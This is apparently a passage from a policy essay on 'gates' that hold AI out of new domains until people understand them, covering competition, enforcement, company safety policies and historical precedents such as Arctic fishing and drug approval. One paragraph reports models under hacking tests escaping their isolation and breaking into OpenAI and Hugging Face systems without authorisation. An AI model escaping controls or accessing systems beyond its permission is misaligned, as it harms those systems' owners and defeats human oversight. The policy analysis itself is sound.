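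The methods that promise the greatest speed tend to give ordinary people the least reason for trust. A child from a selected embryo would grow up among ordinary people and learn from them, and someone with a better typing implant would be much the same person as before. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulations are much more likely to end up with altered values. The deeper parts of the brain, which matter especially for values, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model, and engineers might fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. An emulated person would also be isolated by her speed. If she ran at 1,000 times normal speed, a neighbour's one-minute pause would feel like almost 17 hours, so she would probably spend most of her time with other emulations.

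People could limit what they delegate. The emulated ecologist could look for effects that others missed and suggest better questions, while her neighbours ranked the outcomes themselves. This would be useful, but AI assistants can already do similar work, and the neighbours would still need time to learn and agree.

### Enhancing people slowly

Christiano has argued that people should change their minds and bodies slowly even if they could do it quickly. The moral changes people know and trust usually happen as many of them think and talk together, gradually adjust their customs and raise new generations. Christiano would have people change the things they dislike about themselves one at a time, using what they learn from philosophy and psychology at each stage to choose the next step. Someone who became far wiser in a week might be right, but nobody else would have had time to see how the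 change happened.

A gate would probably require similar caution, because it should be strictest about changes to people's judgment. People would have to understand the effects of an enhancement before relying on it to help them understand anything else.

But if the gate is already under time pressure, slow enhancement will come too late to relieve it. Suppose 40 new domains arrive each year, people can clear 10 a year at first, and each careful round of enhancement takes 25 years and doubles the clearance rate. People would need 50 years to match the arrival rate, and by then 1,250 domains would be waiting. If the arrival rate grew, people would fall much further behind.

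This delay matters less for Christiano's own plan, because much less of what AI does would have to wait for people. Slow enhancement could still make later generations better judges, but anyone running a gate in the next few decades would have to do it with a mind much like the ones people have now.

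## Whether a gate could survive competition

A company that keeps its AI out of a new domain until people understand it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait, and a government may fall behind a rival state in the same way. If those who wait keep losing influence to those who don't, the gate will eventually fail, even if the reasons for it are good.

### What it costs to wait alone

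Christiano argued in the 2018 interview that if everyone's property were completely secure, anyone worried about AI could keep what they had and take as long as they liked to understand it. But nobody yet owns most of the resources that people could one day use, especially in space, and whoever develops technology fastest will claim the largest share. In Christiano's view, a slow country would therefore lose ground to faster ones even if nobody attacked it.

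Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parties start with equal resources. One observes a gate and grows 10% a year, while the other lets AI act wherever it can and grows 30% a year. With continuous compounding, after ten years the first has e¹, or 2.7 times, its original resources, and the second has e³, or 20 times. The first party's share of their joint resources has fallen from half to 12%, so it has lost most of its influence despite being much richer than when it started.

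The share depends only on the difference between the growth rates, d, and the number of years, t:

share of the party that waits = 1 / (1 + e^(d × t))

| Difference in growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 6 points | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| 2 points | 48% | 45% | 40% |

The party that waits loses less share if it opens the most valuable domains first. Suppose the rival's extra 20 points of growth all come from new domains, and the cautious party opens the quarter of them that holds 70% of the value, as in the earlier backlog example. It then grows 24% a year, the difference shrinks to 6 points, and its share after ten years is 35% instead of 12%. The cautious party also loses less if its wait is short. If it falls behind for two years and then matches its rival's growth, its share drops to 40% and stays there.

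Christiano proposed decoupling partly to avoid this kind of loss, since people's AIs would keep competing while the people thought. A gate offers no such protection. However, the illustration assumes that everything the faster party tries turns out well, and a disaster in one new domain could wipe out years of extra growth.

Christiano guessed that without competition, the problem might still be about a third as large, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical. For example, even a world government with no rivals would have to explain to patients why it was delaying a cure.

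### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose that several parties agree to a gate. Each may still gain by breaking it in secret. Someone who cares only about the expected payoff will comply if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the others detect a violation, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the rule. To take another invented example, if the gain is 10 and the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty has to be above 33. If inspectors catch 90% of violations, a penalty of just over 11 is enough. If they catch 5%, it has to be above 200.

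A penalty can't take more than the violator has to lose. A company worth 25 cannot pay a fine of 33, so even if the penalty takes everything it owns, inspectors have to catch more than 40% of violations to deter it. For a state, the limit is what other states are willing to do to it. If the gain is lasting military superiority, the violator may be too powerful to punish by the time anyone finds out. This makes a gate much easier to enforce for a new fertiliser than for a new weapon.

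### Reasons to hold back

A party needs no outside penalty if it expects to lose more than it gains from the forbidden action. Suppose the gain is still 10, but the violator has a one-in-five chance of losing 60. The expected loss is 12, so a party that believes these numbers will hold back even if nobody is watching.

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *AI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, hoped the United States and China would show this kind of restraint. He thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence. If both governments came to agree, he thought, each would stop its own companies out of self-interest, and the two could then work together to stop everyone else. The arrangement would fail if either government thought it could control such a system and use it to dominate the world. Aguirre thought both were closer to that belief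 in 2025.

Self-interest protects some domains much better than others. An AI that escapes control would harm the country that built it. But a soil bacterium may do most of its damage on other people's land, and a company that simulates possibly sentient creatures would earn money while the creatures bore any suffering. A gate would need the most outside enforcement in cases like the last two.

Agreement is also easier among a few parties. Christiano said in 2018 that he would rather not see new AI developers appear, other things being equal, because each one makes agreement and regulation harder. More parties also mean more chances for someone to misjudge the danger, and a single mistake can do permanent harm if the action is irreversible. If each party has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a closed domain is safe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about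 10% with two parties and 64% with twenty.

Liability could make companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine high autonomy, intelligence and generality. Companies would then pay for the damage these systems do even if they had not been negligent. Companies whose systems have only one or two of these properties would get a safe harbour and would usually pay only if they had been negligent. This would push developers towards safer designs without telling them exactly what to build. Legislators could adapt the idea to a gate by making companies strictly liable for what their AI does in closed domains.

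However, a court has to recognise harm before it can award damages. If nobody can say whether the treated soil is healthy, the neighbours will find it hard to prove a loss. Penalising entry into a closed domain would therefore work better than waiting for proof of damage. Damages are also useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or collect them.

A law that binds every company in a country removes much of the disadvantage of complying, because local competitors have to wait too, though it does nothing about competitors abroad. Companies may not be able to arrange a shared wait for themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly do good. An agreement between competitors to keep a product off the market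 is the sort of thing antitrust law exists to prevent, so a gate that companies ran together would probably need the government's permission.

### Watching actions rather than research

Actions usually leave traces that research does not. A small team can design a soil bacterium on computers without outsiders noticing. But to make money from it, the team has to manufacture it, sell it to farmers and put it in fields, where anyone who sequences a soil sample can find it. A redesigned payment system has to handle real payments, which banks and regulators can see. Customers, competitors and former employees can also report violations, which raises the chance of detection in the deterrence formula.

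Outsiders can observe some research too. Aguirre favours limiting the computing power developers may use for AI, partly because inspectors can measure and audit it. The chips are scarce, like uranium, so a few countries could control who gets them. But inspectors can't tell what a data centre's AI is studying from how much computing power it uses, so by measuring computing power they could enforce a cap on model size more easily than a ban on studying a particular subject.

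The parties also give up less under a gate than under a ban on research. They can continue their research, so they may be able to catch up quickly if a rival breaks the rule, which reduces what the rival gains by cheating. But that research can also leave a party with a finished design, and the party can then stop complying overnight.

Policing actions works badly for software, because someone can use a program seconds after writing it. The user may be anywhere, and investigators may never identify them. In 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without authorisation, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier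 AI, part II*.

In domains like this, people would have to police the research as well, for instance by requiring isolated computers and outside monitoring. Persuasion raises a similar difficulty, since an AI's message can look just like a person's. Military uses are harder still, because states hide them.

### What companies promise if a rival goes ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Neither policy is a gate, because neither keeps AI out of a new domain until people can judge its results there. But both companies have had to decide what to do if they hold back and a rival does not.

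The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

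Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the reasoning at more length. The total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also makes three promises that depend on what competitors do:

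| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
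| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up its own progress.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lasts only as long as its lead. If competitors are six months behind, the company might wait six months, which is too short to learn whether a microbe survives a winter and the following summer. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single reckless competitor would release Anthropic from it. In that case Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic (2026) clarified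 in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, approaches a careless rival from the other direction. OpenAI sets requirements for itself and reserves the right to change them. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

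1. confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have really changed;
2. say publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions give outsiders something to check, and the public announcement would make it harder for a company to retreat quietly. But a company can meet the requirement about overall risk while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose ten companies each release a system that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can call its own contribution small, though together they add about one percentage point. Requiring a company to stay more protective than the rival also guarantees little safety if the rival has almost no protection.

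In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause about rivals may change.

People disagree about how much Anthropic's retreat matters. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new policy by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, points out that earlier versions already allowed for revision if rivals made no similar commitments. One purpose of the original commitments was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because they would have to stop without them. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, since the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

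Both points are reasons not to rely on voluntary gates. A promise that allows for revision under competition is weakest when a company has most reason to break it, and the company may rewrite the promise even if it makes no such allowance.

### Slowing down in practice

OpenAI slowed down on its own in the summer of 2026. In early August, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. It paused some work and slowed the model's development, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August, OpenAI described stronger security for its research and wider monitoring of what models write as they reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, which a less careful competitor could avoid.

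On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the suspicion. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the release would need stronger safeguards. This came only 25 days after Constantin reported the slowdown. A leading company had accepted a delay and a noticeable cost on its own, but a gate might require it to wait for years.

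Many people in the industry want a way to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

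The companies' leaders have made similar requests. In June OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, a week after Anthropic made a related statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that companies might have to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). By October OpenAI favoured joint action by developers, along with government measures to change incentives, help with monitoring and encourage international cooperation. It promised detailed proposals soon.

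A company risks little by asking for a rule that nobody has written, so these requests are weaker evidence than the Astra delay. They do suggest that a government that wanted to impose a gate would find allies inside the companies. But the requests are mostly for slower development. A gate would let development continue and make companies wait to use the results, which might cost them more, since they earn their money by using the results.

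### What governments have done

In mid-2026, the US government was still looking for a national approach to advanced AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security at the start of June, and OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules the next day. The proposal would build those rules from recent and pending state laws, including ones from California, New York and Illinois. Around the same time, two House members put forward a bipartisan draft bill.

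A gate would work better under federal rules than under separate state laws, because a company could not escape federal rules by moving its work to another state. The federal rules would have to give a public body the power to keep AI out of a domain, even if the company that built the AI thought the domain was safe.

That body would also have to publish its reasons for closing and opening each domain. If officials could forbid a product and later allow it without giving reasons, companies might conclude that access depended on bargaining rather than on what people had learned.

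Restrictions on particular models are easier to avoid. A government could order a company to withdraw a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Chinese developers offer some of their models for download.

This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on restraint by a few American developers, because their customers can go elsewhere. A gate on actions would be harder to avoid this way. If the law forbade a company in the United States to release a certain microbe, the ban would apply whether the design came from an American or a Chinese model. But the company's competitors in other countries could still release it.

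Governments have been slow to agree on international rules, even for weapons. They began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and still have no treaty on them. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

If countries needed more than a decade to agree on rules for each new domain, AI would be far ahead of them by the time they finished. An international gate would need one general agreement on how to open and close domains, which national bodies could apply without a new treaty each time. States would probably agree to include military domains last.

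### Whether people can choose the future at all

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks whether competition might permanently override people's choices. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen the change, but nobody had the choice.

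Assadi thinks people could avoid an evolutionary future in three ways. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants. Separate states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and still survive. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

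P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions are also absent. With invented values of 80%, 70% and 60%, the product is about 34%. To get it below 1% with three equal values, one would have to give each remedy a chance of almost 80% of arriving if the earlier ones failed. Assadi does not argue for any particular figure, only that people need very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the danger. The true probability could also be higher than the product, since a world government might exist and still fail to prevent the outcome.

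In the growth example, the party that waited ended up with 12% of the resources, which is dangerous if its rival can seize them. If defense were strong enough to prevent this, the party could keep its gate for as long as it liked. Assadi mentions the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whom farmers could not reach before sea travel improved. But a gate in one country would still not keep out microbes from another.

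States would have trouble coordinating even if they were all rational. First, a country might be unable to prove that it was keeping AI out of a closed military domain without revealing secrets that its enemies could use. Second, no court can force a powerful state to keep its word. Assadi describes possible remedies, such as requiring states to deposit large sums that they would lose by breaking a treaty, or having rivals jointly build robots to enforce it.

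The rivals would have to trust what they had built. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write code for nuclear inspections that looked correct but gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because a system like today's neural networks might understand its own code no better than people understand their brains.

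Rules that put a country at a disadvantage can nevertheless last a long time. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every disadvantageous practice. If growth and invention slow, the pressure could return.

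Assadi is concerned with the very long run, but a gate might not need that freedom to last forever, because it has to hold in each domain only until people understand that domain. The next few decades may still be harder in one respect, because AI could make the reward for breaking a rule much larger than anything a country gains by building reactors.

Assadi also warns that a world government could become a tyranny and, with no competitors to fall behind, could let its economy and science stagnate. Tyrannical rulers might find a gate useful, because they could keep closed any domain that threatened them and claim that people did not yet understand it. Assadi thinks coordination among separate states may be more promising. People in one country could then at least see which domains another had opened and ask their own government why it was still waiting.

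## Past cases in which action had to wait for knowledge

Nobody has yet restricted AI to entering new domains only as fast as people come to understand them, but governments and scientists have made fishing fleets, mining companies, biologists and drug makers wait until someone knew more about what they wanted to do. The rules varied considerably, as did the pressure to break them.

### An ocean closed before anyone fished it

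Ice used to cover the central Arctic Ocean all year, so nobody has fished there commercially. Part of it is now open water for some of each year. The area beyond any country's fishing zone covers about 2.8 million square kilometres, according to ArcticToday's *A long-awaited Central Arctic Ocean commercial fishing ban takes effect* (2021), and scientists know little about what lives there.

In the 1980s, with no rule in place, trawlers from several countries began catching pollock in a patch of international water in the Bering Sea known as the Donut Hole. They took about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989, and by 1992 there was almost nothing left to catch. The countries agreed on a ban only after the collapse, and the pollock have never recovered enough for fishing to resume.

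Governments restricted fishing in the central Arctic Ocean before commercial fishing began there. Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), the European Union, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed a treaty in October 2018, and it took effect in June 2021. The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, bars each party's vessels from commercial fishing in the area until the parties or a regional fisheries body adopt measures to manage fishing there sustainably. The ban lasts 16 years, until 2037, and then continues for five years at a time unless a party objects.

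The parties set up a joint research programme to find out whether the area has, or will have, fish that fleets could harvest sustainably, and how fishing would affect the other species there. Its scientists share data and meet at least every two years to advise the governments, which decide by consensus. Any one government can therefore keep the area closed if it finds the evidence too weak.

Any single party can also end the ban by objecting to its extension in 2037, whatever scientists have learned by then, or leave at six months' notice. The Wilson Center's *Arctic Fisheries Agreement Enters Force* describes the limited term as a compromise among the parties' different interests.

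The treaty also addresses the problem that people can learn some things only by acting. It adds a stage between research and commercial fishing, called "exploratory fishing", in which countries make limited catches to find out whether an industry could work. A country would have to tell the others its plans, give them a chance to comment, and report the results. This is much like allowing the soil bacterium on isolated plots before open fields.

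The parties missed a June 2024 deadline to agree on detailed rules for exploratory fishing, according to the WWF Global Arctic Programme's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait*. The CAOFA Conference of the Parties' record of its annual meeting, *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), shows that the draft still had many disputed passages a year later. The parties were still negotiating in Tokyo in February 2026, according to the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026), whose representatives took part. At the 2025 meeting, the head of the research programme's scientific group also asked governments to contribute more staff and ships.

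David Balton, who chaired the talks that produced the treaty, reports that the ban was still in place in June 2026 and that Russia had kept attending the meetings despite the war in Ukraine (*This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, 2026). That is a good record, but so far hardly anyone has had a reason to break the ban. The parties wrote in the treaty that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable there in the near future. The treaty will face a harder test if large numbers of valuable fish move north.

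### Metals on the deep seabed

Mining companies have a stronger reason to hurry, because potato-sized lumps called nodules on the floor of the Pacific contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of humankind, and companies need permission from the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to look for them or mine them. The ISA adopted rules for exploring for nodules in 2000 but is still negotiating the rules for mining them.

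People mainly need to know how much damage mining the seabed would do and whether life there would recover, and they can learn this only slowly. In 2025, Daniel Jones and colleagues reported that tracks left by a 1979 test of mining equipment were still visible 44 years later, although some animals had returned. The nodules, which many animals live on, take millions of years to grow.

ISA members also disagree about how much knowledge would be enough. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Vanuatu proposed a way to judge whether the scientific evidence was adequate. Delegates discussed the difference between the "best available science" and "sufficient scientific evidence", but reached no consensus. The difference matters for any gate, because a rule that requires only the best available evidence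 can let people act when almost nothing is known.

By the end of that session, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause until people had filled the gaps in their knowledge. Other members wanted the mining rules finished soon.

Waiting has also slowed the research. Companies with exploration contracts are supposed to study the areas they hope to mine, but the head of the ISA's technical commission reported that many had spent far less than planned. The companies blamed the lack of mining rules. They have little reason to pay for years of surveys without knowing whether they will ever be allowed to mine. The research needed before AI can act in a new domain could stall in the same way if it relied on funding from the companies waiting for permission.

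The island state of Nauru made the first serious attempt to end the wait in 2021. Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause in the ISA's own procedures that gave the ISA two years to finish its rules. After that, the ISA would have to consider applications without them. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the ISA still approved no mining.

The United States then offered a way around the ISA. It has never joined the convention, and a 1980 US law allows the government to license mining in international waters. In March 2025 The Metals Company's US subsidiary announced it would apply under that law. On 24 April President Trump signed an order to speed up such licences. Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's secretary-general, had already warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

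The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, changed its rules in January 2026. *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a company can now apply for exploration and mining together, with a single environmental study for both. This removes a stage at which people could learn from exploration before deciding about mining. In March NOAA received a combined application from The Metals Company for part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, where most of the known nodules lie.

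Conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of the company's exploration application. The Center for Biological Diversity complains in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA had not let the public see studies of the likely effects. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies have followed its example. The areas claimed under US law are now about as large as those the ISA has licensed, as Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports.

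The US government has also begun to open its own seabed, over which the ISA has no authority. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that in November a company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres.

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the requirement to wait for knowledge has not quite failed. But one country outside the agreement may be able to end the wait for everyone, because companies that see a rival start mining will not want to hold back. Some participants at the July meeting feared a race to the bottom on environmental standards.

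Greenpeace also told delegates that the US application included data that The Metals Company's subsidiaries had gathered under their ISA contracts. If so, the research that the ISA allowed during the wait helped the company apply to the US instead of waiting longer.

### Splicing genes in stages

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments.

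About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this idea into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
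| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, and cabinets for all open work |
| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, sealed cabinets, and showers for people leaving |

Researchers also had to use bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory, which the guidelines grouped into three levels. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain, K-12. EK2 was a weakened version, with no more than about one cell in 100 million expected to survive or pass on its new DNA. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm that weakness. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, including any release into the environment.

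Scientists then measured some of the risks. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists reviewed the evidence on K-12 and concluded that it could not easily become an epidemic strain. To test the original worry directly, NIH researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and fed the living bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory. The mice did not become infected.

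The NIH relaxed its guidelines as this evidence came in. From January 1979 it exempted many experiments and lowered the required level for others. In January 1980 it allowed most work with K-12 at P1, and in April 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. The process took less than eight years from Berg's letter, and researchers could do a good deal of useful work throughout.

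Some researchers were tempted to cut corners, especially in the race to make human insulin. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. A Harvard group took its experiments to a P4 laboratory in England. Genentech avoided the strictest requirements by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and it announced success in 1978. The guidelines did not legally bind Genentech because it had no NIH money, but it said it would follow them.

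Scientists did most of the judging, but residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did some of it. In 1976 the city council stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study the question. The board heard from scientists on both sides, and early in 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. Its members were not experts, but within months they had learned enough to make a recommendation that both the city and the universities accepted.

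Releasing modified organisms outdoors took longer. Researchers in California had made a bacterium that protected plants from frost, and the NIH approved a field trial in 1983. A court blocked it the next year, and the first trials took place only in 1987. Before then, the company Advanced Genetic Sciences injected the bacterium into trees on its roof without permission, and the Environmental Protection Agency fined it. Laboratory work had been routine for years by that time, so people were treating release as a separate domain with its own questions.

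### Drugs that companies may not sell yet

Drug companies have faced the strongest and longest temptation of the four groups. In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the evidence is good enough, but as with lithium, nobody has to explain how the drug works.

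The economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a successful drug takes about eight years from its first test in people to approval. Trials take up most of that time, and the FDA's review takes a little over a year. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

A company may lose a great deal of money during the years it waits for FDA approval of a drug, yet the rule requiring approval has lasted more than eighty years. It applies to every company that wants to sell a drug in the United States, including foreign ones, so waiting does not put a company behind its rivals in that market. Pharmacies and insurers would mostly refuse an unapproved drug anyway. The rule works less well for products that sellers can describe as something other than drugs. In 2016 Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler counted 570 American clinics advertising stem-cell treatments,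 most of which the FDA had never approved.

Critics have long argued that the wait kills more people than it saves. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while its extra caution compared with other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. Critics also point out that officials get the blame if they approve a harmful drug, but seldom if people die waiting for a good one. Whoever decides when AI may act in a new domain would have the same reason to wait too long.

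These estimates depend on guesses about which drugs companies would have sold under weaker rules, and how many of those would have been useless or harmful. Some dangerous drugs get through even with strict rules. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

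The evidence about the speed of the review itself is better. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines. Review times fell by about half. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers can shorten the wait without lowering the standard for approval, but deadlines may tempt reviewers to lower it.

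### Where the rules held

| | Arctic fishing | Deep-sea mining | Recombinant DNA | New drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to know | Whether fishing could be sustainable | How much damage mining does, and whether life recovers | Whether modified bacteria could spread disease | Whether benefits outweigh harms |
| Who decided | Ten parties, by consensus | ISA members, with the US now acting alone | Mainly the NIH, advised by scientists | The FDA |
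| How long it took | At least 16 years from 2021, unless parties agree to open it or leave | Still unfinished, 26 years after the first exploration rules | Under eight years, in stages | About eight years for each drug |
| Who was tempted | Fishing fleets, but hardly at all yet | Mining companies and governments that want metals | Researchers and companies racing to make insulin | Every drug company |
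| Did it hold? | Yes, so far | So far, but close to failing | Mostly, with a few violations | Yes, with leaks at the edges |

The Arctic rule has held while the potential gains were small and distant, and drug approval has held because one authority controls a market that companies badly want to enter. Recombinant DNA falls between the two, since the NIH controlled much of the research money and opened the field quickly enough that few people had reason to defy it. The ISA has neither advantage, because seabed metals may be worth a lot soon and a country that never joined can license companies itself.

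Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. But none of them shows a requirement to wait for knowledge lasting when several independent powers could each gain a great deal at once by acting. Governments would face that situation with the most valuable uses of AI.

AI would also open many domains at the same time. The Arctic fishing treaty covered a single domain, and it came into force 13 years after Congress called for one in 2008. At the hypothetical rate of 40 new domains a year, another would arrive every nine days. The FDA comes closest to that pace, approving about 50 new drugs in a typical year. It can do so because companies run their long trials in parallel and reviewers ask much the same questions about every drug. Each new AI domain, however, would need its own questions.

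The people who wanted to break these rules were also slow. Twenty months after announcing its plan, The Metals Company was still waiting for a permit, and its opponents had used the time to negotiate, protest and sue. A fishing company would have needed ships able to work among ice. An AI already in control of a laboratory could act the same day, so people would have to prepare a way to stop it beforehand.
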